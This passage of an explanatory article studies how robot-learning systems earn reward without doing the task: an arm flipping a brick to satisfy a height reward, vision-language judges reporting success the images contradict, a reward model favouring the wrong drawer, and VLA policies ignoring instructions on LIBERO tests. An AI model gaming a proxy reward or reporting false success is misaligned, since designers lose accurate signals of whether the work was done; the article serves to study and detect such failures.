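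The paper's formula is different because its reward for grasping doesn't grow with height. The arm receives 0.125 at each step when its fingertips are near the brick, 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, and 1.00 when the bricks are stacked. The fullest version adds terms that vary smoothly with distance. Popov and colleagues note that the 3 cm condition is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". They attribute the flip to a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". If that point was on the underside, a flipped 4 cm brick would meet the 3 cm condition while lying on the table.

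Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. An arm that flips the brick by step 30 and then waits earns 0.25 for each of the remaining 120 steps, a total of 30. An arm that has the bricks stacked by step 80 earns at least 70, so flipping is not the best policy under this formula. But random movements are much more likely to knock a brick over than to stack it, and training reinforces behaviour that has already earned reward.

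Popov and colleagues describe another failure, in which the arm held on to the brick because it would have lost the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. Suppose the arm lifts the brick by step 30 and tries to stack it at step 80, with a probability p of success, and earns nothing more if it fails. Its expected total is 50 × 0.25 + 70p, against 30 for holding on. Trying to stack gives a higher expected total only if p is above 25%, and a policy that has just learned to grasp will succeed much less often than that. After further work on the reward and the starting positions, the team's policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

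In each case, the reward was a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. Training searches for the policy with the highest average proxy score, regardless of what the designers intended. The proxy may match their intent for every behaviour they had in mind, but the search also covers behaviours they never considered. More training won't necessarily help, because a more thorough search is also more likely to find a behaviour where the proxy and the intent differ.

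### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The reward for grasping is an example of *shaping*, an extra reward for partial progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards are safe to add in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ should have the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, and the *potential* Φ is any function that gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how close the state is to success. The discount γ makes later rewards count slightly less. If γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel over a complete run, leaving Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

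If the potential Φ is 0.25 while the arm holds the brick and 0 otherwise, lifting the brick earns 0.25 once and dropping it loses 0.25. Holding it for another 120 steps earns nothing, so the arm loses little by trying to stack. A potential also prevents a robot from collecting rewards by going in circles. If every metre towards a target earned a point and riding away carried no penalty, a robot could earn points forever by circling. With a potential, riding away loses what the approach earned. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that lacked this form.

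Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to change which policies are best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any other addition to the reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task. But the guarantee applies to the best policy, which training may never reach. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for several learning algorithms this kind of shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial value estimates, so it acts as a hint about where to start looking.

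Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so it can't repair a wrong goal. If the main reward is the height of a block's underside, flipping the block remains as good as stacking it, whatever potential the designers add. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, however, most successful uses of reward training in robotics have relied on simpler shaping that can change the best policy.

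### The written reward as evidence

A robot could instead treat the formula as a clue to what its designers wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose this in *Inverse Reward Design*. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind:

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\* · φ̃)

The written reward is a list of weights w̃ on features such as grass or dirt, and w\* is the list the designers meant. φ̃ is the average total of each feature under the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designers are at writing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula then gives a probability for each possible w\*.

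In Lavaland, a simulated grid, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a planner that allows for mistakes in the written reward. In one version, the designer gives 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets that lava might exist. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the test map is lava. Since the training map has no lava, every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there. The planner samples several plausible rewards, gives each square the lowest value that any of them assigns to it, and picks the best route using those values. It entered lava less often than a planner that took the written reward literally.

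This caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method has only worked on small maps with simple rewards. It is better suited to situations that the designers overlooked than to mistakes about situations they considered, so it probably wouldn't have prevented the flipped brick. It relies on the written reward producing good behaviour in the training environment, but the arm flipped the brick in the simulation for which the reward was written. A robot using the method might infer that its designers wanted the brick upside down.

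### Vision-language models as judges

Many researchers now have a vision-language model watch the robot and score its progress towards a written instruction. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used such scores as the only reward on 40 tasks, in four simulators and on a real robot. Each robot began with random movements. The paper then compared true success with perceived success, which was the highest progress the model reported.

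When GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, many tasks ended with high perceived success but almost no true success. The researchers reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. Inferring success that the images contradicted caused 42% of failures for GPT-5 and 38% for Gemini 3 Pro. In some of these failures, the model mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, which is nearly the same mistake that people made in 2017.

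The team's own judge, SOLE-R1, made this kind of error in 9% of its failures. More often, it failed because its scores stayed too low or too flat for the robot to learn from. Robots trained with SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini 3 Pro. The percentages for causes of failure come from a small number of rollouts, which SOLE-R1's developers classified themselves. The comparison of perceived and true success is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on their reading of the videos.

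Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a gap between reward and true success that grew while success was rising, so no fall in success would have warned the designers. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of several, using scores from Robometer, a reward model for robots. For comparison, they trained the same policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They then ran the policies on a real arm without further training.

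| Reward | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, re-rendered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

"Wrong drawer" covers only rollouts in which the requested drawer never opened far enough. The real-arm percentages are less precise because each comes from 120 trials, but the difference between Robometer and task completion is still larger than chance would readily explain.

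Robometer didn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen. If training also penalises departures from the initial policy, the ideal result is

p_new(τ) ∝ p_old(τ) × e^(r(τ)/T)

where τ is a rollout, r(τ) is its score, and T sets the strength of the penalty. Under weak training, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average score is above the average of the rollouts it competes with. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, but the average over all rollouts was only 0.32, because most failures achieved very little. As a rough illustration, suppose every rollout scores exactly the average for its outcome, and T = 0.5. The formula then raises successes from 17% to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to about 23%, both at the expense of rollouts that did almost nothing.

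The usual accuracy test didn't reveal the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. This fell to 54% when the failure involved the wrong drawer, but such failures were too rare among all failures to lower the overall figure much.

Luo and colleagues turned the formula into a check that designers can run before training. Designers let the initial policy attempt the task, label the outcomes, and see whether wrong-object failures score above their competitors. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they had made the prediction beforehand. In one of these, a block-stacking task, the share of rollouts that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%. The check only covers failures that someone has thought of, and nobody would have had a label for flipped bricks before seeing one.

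To fix this, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place after each simulated rollout, renders the images again, and has Robometer score the new images. If the robot opened the wrong drawer, these images show no progress. The last row of the table shows the result.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines how reward models score the same run differently when someone paraphrases the task. A language model can also write the reward formula as program code. Engineers can read such code, unlike a judging model's weights, but they could easily approve "brick at least 3 cm above the table" without asking which point on the brick the program measures.

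### How designers find these gaps

Watching videos is the simplest method, and it works well for obvious failures like a flipped brick. It works less well if the viewer sees the same misleading picture as the judge, so a second camera angle is useful. Rarer failures are also easy to miss. For example, in ten clips from the drawer task, a viewer would expect to see one or two wrong drawers before training with Robometer and two or three afterwards.

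A second measure can reveal such changes if the robot hasn't trained on it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provides a set of simple test environments, each with a performance score hidden from the learning program. In the drawer study, the positions of the drawers in the simulator served the same purpose. The success rate alone would not have been enough, since it rose under every reward. If designers start training on the second measure, it becomes a proxy too, and they need another one.

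Tests on a real robot reveal tricks that depend on faulty physics in the simulator. Such tests showed that the wrong-drawer habit didn't depend on faulty physics. But a physical test may add little when the reward is at fault, because a robot can turn a real brick upside down as easily as a simulated one.

### Unforeseen solutions that designers want

Designers often train by reward because they don't know the best way to do a task, so some surprises are welcome. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* describes Dactyl, a robot hand whose policy trained on about a hundred years of simulated experience, gathered in 50 hours. For precise grips, the hand tended to use its little finger where a person would use the index or middle finger. This may be because the robot's little finger can move in one more way than those fingers. A reward for gripping as people do would have discouraged a good solution.

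A robot has earned the reward without doing the task if its designers, knowing exactly how it earned the reward, would not accept the task as done. They can often check this by measuring the result in a way the reward didn't use. An object held with the little finger is still held, whichever camera or sensor they use, but flipping a brick over instead of stacking it leaves nothing on top of the blue brick.

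After training with Robometer, the share of rollouts that opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 percentage points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. The remaining 4.8 points came from rollouts in which the arm opened both the requested drawer and the upper one. The simulator counted these as successes, but someone who had asked for the middle drawer might not.

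## Robot arms that ignore the instruction: the LIBERO tests

A robot arm that opens the wrong drawer may have learned from a faulty reward, or it may have learned to ignore instructions. The designers of a vision-language-action model (VLA) intend the written instruction to determine which task the arm does. The usual evidence that it does so had been a high score on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks from 2023. In October 2025, two groups of researchers changed one part of the tasks at a time, and success rates often collapsed. In some runs, the arm moved in nearly the same way when the researchers replaced the original instruction with a string of random letters.

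### How a policy can score above 90% without using the words

LIBERO simulates a Franka Emika Panda arm. VLA researchers mostly use 40 of its tasks, in four suites of ten. The Spatial suite varies where objects are placed, the Object suite varies which object to move, and the Goal suite varies the task in one fixed scene. Tasks in the Long suite have several steps. Researchers fine-tune a VLA on demonstrations of these tasks, give it an instruction such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and usually count its successes in 50 attempts at each task. π0, a VLA introduced by the company Physical Intelligence in 2024, succeeds about 94% of the time, and its successor π0.5 about 95%.

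A policy that ignored the forty instructions might still often do the right task, even though they call for different actions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. The instruction, objects, background and goal stay the same. Hou and Zhao also note in *LangGap* (2026) that most layouts come with only one task.

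Let o be the camera image, l the instruction and π(o, l) the policy's action. If each scene always comes with the same instruction, then some function f gives l = f(o), and the policy

π′(o) = π(o, f(o))

acts identically throughout the test without receiving any words. The score can't distinguish π from π′, just as 200 flawless demonstrations could not determine k in the cup example.

### Two benchmarks that change one thing at a time

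An experimenter can tell these policies apart by changing one part of the task, keeping the rest fixed and comparing the success rates. To interpret the result, the experimenter also needs to know whether the change should alter the right action. A new target should alter it, but a paraphrase of the same instruction should not. A policy that ignores the instruction will pass every test with paraphrases and fail nearly every test with new targets, so good results on paraphrases alone don't show whether the policy understands language well or ignores it.

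LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the instruction or the surroundings. Some of the changed instructions are paraphrases, and others set new tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, an open-source VLA. They reported that success fell from over 90% to 0%, which applies to OpenVLA and π0 when objects moved or tasks changed. Some other changes did less harm, and π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on the Goal suite after the objects had moved. When the researchers moved an object gradually, success dropped to zero soon after 0.2 units of distance for OpenVLA and π0, and after about 0.4 for π0.5.

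In individual rollouts of the salad dressing task, the arm picked up a can of alphabet soup when the can stood in place of the dressing. When the dressing was removed and nothing replaced it, the arm closed its gripper on air. When the instruction was "xxx" or "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm picked up the dressing as usual.

The tests with moved objects are better evidence than these rollouts. A policy has to output some movement, and the training demonstrations probably never showed an arm waiting because its target was missing or its instruction made no sense. When an object had only been moved, a correct movement existed, but the arm went to the object's old position.

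In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made seven kinds of change to the same tasks and tested ten models. The table gives success rates for π0, OpenVLA-OFT (a retrained version of OpenVLA) and another VLA, UniVLA.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 50.3% |
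| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 34.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 59.1% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 25.3% |

Fei and colleagues summarise the worst results as a fall in success rates from 95% to below 30%, but their results show that the fall depends heavily on the model. OpenVLA-OFT did relatively well with a new viewpoint because it also has a wrist camera, which the researchers left unchanged. A version without the wrist camera fell from 95.3% to 16.8%. Among the layout changes, adding objects to the table made little difference to several models, including π0, but moving the target lowered success a lot.

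Rewording the instruction lowered the ten models' success rates by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop among the seven types of change. To find out why the drop was so small, the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate on the Object suite barely changed. When they named a different target in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the original object.

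They conclude that models tend to ignore instructions "completely". This fits OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite, but it is too strong for VLAs in general. π0's score fell 33 points when the instructions were reworded, which would not have happened if it made no use of the words.

### When the wording matters

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, replaced every instruction with "do something". π0's average success rate fell from 94% to about 26%, so the original instructions clearly contributed to its success. Their contribution varied by suite.

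| Suite | π0, original | π0, "do something" | π0.5, original | π0.5, "do something" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.8% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 47.8% |
| Object | 98.8% | 43.4% | 98.4% | 56.2% |
| Goal | 95.8% | 2.2% | 97.2% | 10.8% |
| Long | 85.2% | 30.2% | 89.6% | 72.8% |

The ten Goal tasks share one scene, so nothing in the image shows which of them to do. According to Hou and Zhao, a policy that ignores language can succeed at most 1/k of the time when k tasks share a scene. For ten tasks this is 10%, close to what π0.5 achieved. In the other suites the layout differs between tasks and often shows which one to do. On the Long suite, π0.5 kept about four fifths of its success without being told what to do.

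OpenVLA-OFT behaved differently in the blank-instruction test, where Fei and colleagues report a marked drop in performance only on the Long suite. By the 1/k rule, it should have failed on the Goal suite too, unless small differences in the objects' starting positions revealed the task. We can't infer from one VLA's results which words another VLA relies on.

Zhan and colleagues also changed the instructions in other ways. When they shuffled the words, π0 still succeeded 89% of the time. But when they described a wine bottle as a "sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks", and made similar substitutions elsewhere in the Goal suite, its success rate fell to 7.4%. This is what we would expect if the policy used the instruction as a label for one of the tasks it had practised. A shuffled instruction still contains the words "wine", "bottle" and "cabinet", which identify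 the task, but the reworded one doesn't.

A heavily masked instruction can also be worse than none. π0 succeeded 7.8% of the time when each word had an 80% chance of being replaced by a mask, compared with 25.2% when the instruction was blank. Its movements therefore depend on the text, though often not on what the text means, so "ignoring the instruction" describes π0 poorly.

The benchmark LangGap tests meaning more directly, because it leaves the scene unchanged and changes only the task. Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes and checked in the simulator that each was physically possible. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of rollouts on the original 40 tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. On tasks with a new object to pick up, its success rate was 29.3%, ranging from 0% to 80% between tasks. When the instruction named a new destination, such as the stove instead of the plate, π0.5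 failed in all 260 rollouts.

A policy can fail a new task because it did not follow the instruction or because it could not perform the movement. Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on 56 demonstrations of one new task, and success rose from 3.75% to 90%, so the policy was capable of that movement. But a policy trained on a single task can succeed without using the instruction. Recording what the arm does when it fails is more informative. If it carries out the old task competently, difficulty with the new movement can't be the whole explanation.

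### Why training favours the scene over the words

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) give an example of that kind of failure in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They told three policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, and all three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead. The policies had trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded robot episodes. The spoon task came from one of its sub-datasets, and the Coke task occurred only in another.

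Xing and colleagues trace such shortcuts to two properties of the data. Each sub-dataset contains little variety, because a laboratory tends to record a few tasks in the same room with the same cameras. The sub-datasets also differ greatly from each other, which they call fragmentation. The look of a scene therefore indicates which sub-dataset it resembles, and so which tasks are likely.

To measure variety, they took the first image of each episode and used two pretrained vision networks to turn it into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. The diversity of a sub-dataset is

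S = 1 / mean(e^(−t‖u − v‖²))

where u and v are the lists for two randomly chosen images, and t = 20 in their main comparison. If all the images are identical, S is 1. If every pair has a squared distance of 0.1, S is about 7.4, and at 0.5 it is about 22,000. By this measure, the robot data were far less diverse than ordinary collections of images and text. Even DROID, a robot dataset whose makers aimed for variety, was several orders of magnitude lower. The exponential exaggerates such differences, as the example shows, but their direction is clear. The researchers measured fragmentation with a similar formula that compares images from different sub-datasets.

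They then calculated how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the viewpoint v, predicts a relevant one, such as the task u:

Ī = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a factor, and I is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. Suppose two sub-datasets of equal size have no tasks or viewpoints in common, and that tasks and viewpoints vary independently within each. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset an episode belongs to, and this is exactly one bit of information about the task. The formula becomes

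Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C = 0 and Ī = 1, so the viewpoint gives the task away entirely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C = 8 and Ī = 1/3. But even then the viewpoint still reveals one bit, which is enough to rule out half the tasks. To remove it, the sub-datasets have to overlap, and the shared tasks and viewpoints have to be about equally common in each.

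Xing and colleagues tested this on LIBERO's Spatial suite. They trained policies on two sub-datasets, one with object positions A filmed from viewpoints A and one with positions B filmed from viewpoints B, then tested positions A from viewpoints B and the reverse. They recorded success and the *shortcut degree*, a human judgement of how much the robot did the task paired with the viewpoint in training. Adding viewpoints within each sub-dataset, or bringing the two sets' viewpoints closer together, reduced the shortcut in all three models. But when they raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own, MiniVLA's success dropped to zero, because every viewpoint now identified a task.

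On a physical arm, π0 learned a different object and instruction from each of two viewpoints. With the viewpoints swapped, it succeeded 20% of the time and had a shortcut degree of 0.6. After the team added demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the shortcut disappeared. When the team instead added computer-generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint, success rose from 20% to 55%.

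The instructions vary even less than the images. A recording may contain hundreds of camera frames but usually has one instruction. Hou and Zhao cite an audit of VLA training datasets in which Wanna and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. Training can therefore reduce the error a great deal by using the images, but only a little by using the finer distinctions in the words.

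The data are only part of the cause. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two tasks, each shown from a different viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. In 99% of rollouts, π0 attempted the task it had learned from that viewpoint instead of the requested one. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did this, but it completed the requested task only 10% of the time.

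### Repairs for changed scenes and changed tasks

Some fixes from 2026 help mainly when the scene looks different. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a network to give a stretch of video similar codes even when they altered its viewpoint, lighting or image quality. Their policy then had to predict the code of the next few moments as well as the action, which encourages it to rely on features that survive these changes. It averaged 69.1% on the four visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, against 38.2% for a similar policy trained on the same altered images without this method. The best competing policy, a version of OpenVLA-OFT, averaged 57.7% but did better with new lighting and backgrounds, so the new policy's lead over it came from new viewpoints and image noise.

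Zhan and colleagues had a language model write paraphrases of each instruction for training. Training on these paraphrases raised π0.5's success rate from 81.4% to 90.0% across the LIBERO-Plus changes. On two tasks that they held out of the main training and then taught with short periods of practice, average success rose only from 49.7% to 55.7%.

They also amplified the effect of the instruction while the policy was running. For each possible action a, they computed

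s(a) = s(a | o, ∅) + γ[s(a | o, l) − s(a | o, ∅)]

where s(a | o, l) is the policy's score for the action with the instruction, s(a | o, ∅) is its score with an empty one, and γ is a number above 1. This raised π0's success under "do something" from 26% to 62.5%, and Zhan and colleagues count this as robustness. But "do something" doesn't say which task to do, so the extra successes must come from better guesses based on the scene. On the Goal suite, where the scene gives no clue, π0 still succeeded only 5.4% of the time. They also write that the method may make a robot hesitate when an instruction is this vague, which is hard to reconcile with the result.

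Gerigk and colleagues used a method called *task scrubbing* to directly discourage the use of visual cues. During training, a small extra network learns to identify the task from the image features, while the main training program adjusts those features to make this harder. Because the features keep shifting, the instruction becomes a more dependable guide to the task. With swapped viewpoints, π0's success rose from 0% to 48% and its shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%. For π0.5, the method worked in two of three training runs, but in the third the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%. The researchers chose the strength of the method partly based on success in these swapped scenes, which may have inflated the results. Each test also involved only two tasks, both familiar from training.

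New tasks are harder. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first train the movement-generating part of the policy on images without instructions, then add language and train the whole policy. They reason that without the first stage, this part would start from random numbers and pick up visual shortcuts, and its errors would damage what the pretrained language model already encodes. On LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks, π0.5 succeeded about 1% of the time, while the new policy succeeded 62% of the time on the Spatial suite, 17% on Object, 20% on Goal and 12% on Long. The two policies also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. In a separate simulated pick-and-place test that compared versions of the new policy, adding the image-only stage raised success with unseen objects from 56% to 84%.

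| Repair | What the test changed | Comparison | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Appearance only | 38.2% | 69.1% |
| Zhan and colleagues, paraphrases | Mostly appearance and layout | 81.4% | 90.0% |
| Gerigk and colleagues, π0 | Viewpoint swapped between two known tasks | 0% | 48% |
| Xu and colleagues, average of four suites | The task itself | about 1% | about 28% |

These repairs close much of the gap for changed appearance, but nearly three quarters of rollouts on changed tasks still fail. More varied data may not be enough either. Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on new tasks in familiar scenes, and its success rate on five of them rose from 0% to 28%. When they mixed in the demonstrations of the 40 original tasks, the rate fell to 4%.

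### What simulated failures imply for real arms

Simulators are good for testing whether instructions matter because they can restore a scene exactly and change only the words. On a real table, someone has to put the objects back, and the light may change. But simulated success rates don't transfer to real robots. Simulators simplify contact between objects and produce cleaner camera images, and most of the policies above had just trained on LIBERO's own demonstrations, which make scene-based shortcuts unusually effective.

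Xu and colleagues trained π0.5 on 30 demonstrations per task and asked it to pick one object out of several with a physical arm. It succeeded in 27 of 30 trials with familiar objects and 11 of 20 with unfamiliar ones, while their own policy succeeded in 29 of 30 and 17 of 20. π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks was 1%. The two sets of tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but someone who judged π0.5 only by LIBERO-PRO would have expected it to do much worse.

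Visual shortcuts do occur on real arms, as the test with two viewpoints showed. Gerigk and colleagues trained a variant of SmolVLA to put a green cup on the right and a purple cup on the left, then asked for the opposite. It followed the cup's colour rather than the instruction in 17.5% of trials. When a blue towel had also been in the background of every demonstration with the purple cup, the rate rose to 100%. Each figure comes from one trained network and 40 trials, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the towel was evidently enough to make the network ignore the instruction.

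The builders of a real robot can run a version of LangGap with very little equipment. They leave the table as it was in the demonstrations, give the arm an instruction for a different task it can do there, and record which task it carries out.

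## Looking inside the model: movements tied to positions, not objects

Changing the instruction shows which task an arm carries out, but not how the network arrived at it. Anyone with a copy of the model can also record its activations and change them while the arm is running. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) did this in over 420,000 rollouts with five VLAs and one model that takes no instruction. They conclude that VLAs trained on a benchmark like LIBERO store movements as paths to fixed positions in the workspace, and that the scene determines which path the arm follows. Their experiments show much about where a VLA encodes the task and the movement, but their most striking numbers support this conclusion less than they seem to.

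### Copying activations from one task into another

π0.5 consists of two networks. A vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the *action expert*, uses the result to produce the next 50 actions at once. For each of these actions, a list of numbers called the *residual stream* passes through the expert's 18 layers, and each layer adds its own results to the list.

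*Activation injection* replaces these numbers during a rollout. Grant and colleagues first let the policy complete a task A and recorded the residual stream at every moment. They then put the policy in the scene for a different task B, gave it B's instruction, and overwrote the stream with the recording:

H_B(t, ℓ) ← H_A(t, ℓ)

Here H(t, ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at moment t, and the arrow means the value on the right replaces the one on the left. In the main test on π0.5, the researchers made this replacement at the expert's last two layers, for all 50 actions. They reasoned that if the activations represented a task such as "pick up the cup", the policy could use the new scene to carry it out. If the activations represented a path, the arm would move as it had in scene A.

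To decide which task the arm was following, they compared its actions with those from ordinary runs of A and B. The cosine of two actions is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The comparison is

Δ = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B)

so a positive Δ means that the movement resembled task A more. Any Δ between −0.05 and 0.05 counts as a tie. The *override rate* is A's share of the cases that remain:

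override rate = P(Δ > 0.05, given that |Δ| > 0.05)

For example, cosines of 0.70 with A and 0.30 with B are a win for A, while 0.52 and 0.50 are a tie, which the rate excludes. A second version of the rate keeps the ties and counts every Δ above zero as a win for A. The formula is written for single steps, but the paper presents its main result as a share of rollouts.

| Model | Rollouts | Override rate, without ties | Override rate, with ties | Success at task B |
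|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | – | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

π0.5 produced almost no ties, so its 99.6% holds either way. X-VLA's 99.8% leaves out the 60% of steps that were ties. GR00T's rate depends heavily on the measure. When Grant and colleagues compared the direction in which the hand moved, and kept the ties, only 6.7% of its rollouts resembled task A more. SmolVLA never completed task B under injection, yet it moved more like A only about half the time, so failing at one task doesn't mean doing the other.

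SmolVLA's 52.1% also combines a rate of 78.6% for injection into its action expert with one of 25.6% for injection into its vision-language model, after which the arm tended to stall. Grant and colleagues attribute the low overall rate to the way SmolVLA alternates between the two networks. But SmolVLA's code limited them to overwriting only part of what each layer passes on, leaving the rest of the residual stream unchanged, so a weaker intervention could explain some of the difference. ACT, the model without language, provides no further evidence because injection at the chosen place had no effect on its actions.

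Comparing actions step by step can also make a partial imitation look like a complete one. The researchers therefore measured the distance between whole hand paths, after aligning them to allow for differences in speed. By this measure, π0.5's path was closer to A's in 87.0% of 338 rollouts. On the Long suite, the figure was 45.8%, but it came from only 24 rollouts, many of which injection had cut short.

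### A moved object on a real arm

Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on 335 teleoperated demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e, an industrial arm. With no activations injected, the model succeeded in 160 of 210 rollouts. They then exchanged activations between the task of putting a soft toy in a bowl and the task of stacking a grey block on a blue one.

When the instruction asked for the toy and the injected activations came from stacking, the arm stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 rollouts. When the instruction asked for stacking and the activations came from the toy task, the arm did the toy task in 18 of 26. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it, then did something else. The arm never did the task it hadn't been asked to do in 49 rollouts without injection, and did so once in 48 rollouts with injected random numbers of the same overall size as the activations.

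The team next took the object that the arm had handled during the recording, moved it 10 to 15 cm, and injected the recording again. In all 50 rollouts, the hand went to the recorded position and grasped and released there. It closed on empty air, or on the wrong block if one was there. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them fluently but got the colours wrong.

### Why injection resembles playing back a recording

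These results are less surprising in view of where the injection takes place. The expert's last two layers come just before its output, so overwriting both leaves no route by which the current camera images could affect the movement. π0.5 produces its actions by starting from random numbers, ε, and refining them in ten steps. With the recorded activations in place, every refinement is the recorded one too, and the result is

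x = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A)

where a_A is the recorded action and the bracket is the difference between the two sets of random numbers. Grant and colleagues report that when they reused the random numbers from task A in simulation, the output matched the recorded action exactly. They did the same on the real arm, because fresh random numbers had weakened the effect.

Injecting recorded activations would send the arm to the object's old position even if the policy that produced them tracked every object perfectly. In terms of the cup example, injection sets k to 0 by construction. Without injection, and with the instruction for that task, the same arm reached for the moved object, as if k were close to 1. The 50 rollouts therefore show that the late activations specify a movement to a place and that no later step checks the object's position again, but they don't show that π0.5 ties its movements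 to places when it runs normally.

The injected state may also be one that the model never reaches by itself. Grant and colleagues measured how far the injected activations lay from those in ordinary runs of other tasks. At the first of the two layers, only 0.4% of them fell within the range that contains 95% of ordinary activations. When the ordinary runs included task A, the share rose to 9.1%, so most of the injected states were still unusual. The random numbers were at least as far from the ordinary range, but the arm's movements resembled task A in only 45.5% of 200 simulated rollouts, which is close to chance. This shows that not every large disturbance produces task A, but it doesn't show that A's activations would naturally occur in B's scene.

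Some of the other controls suggest that a high override rate is easy to achieve. When the researchers gave the arm A's recorded activations in shuffled order, π0.5 still had an override rate of 87%, and three versions that they trained on different amounts of data had rates between 70% and 83%. An arm can hardly carry out a task in random order, so a high rate requires only that its movements shift towards A's.

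They also mixed the recorded and live activations in simulation, where α is the recording's share at each layer. At α = 0.25, 4 of 35 rollouts resembled A, and at α = 0.5, 34 did. Because the mixing happens at two layers in a row, an α of 0.5 leaves the live activations with roughly a quarter of the final weight, so the jump doesn't show that the robot follows A's path when the two are weighted equally.

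Evidence about normal operation has to come from runs without injection. π0.5's success rate on LIBERO drops steeply when objects are moved a short distance. On one task of the Long suite, it failed in all 25 rollouts from one range of random starting conditions, but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 23 of 25 in the range where π0.5 always failed, so those starting conditions did not make the task impossible. These results fit movements tied to positions, but the real arm's behaviour does not, because it followed its object when the object was moved. How strongly movements are tied to positions probably depends on the model and on what the demonstrations contained.

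### Empty instructions

Grant and colleagues also ran the models with an empty instruction. The table gives success with the correct instruction and then with none.

| Suite | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
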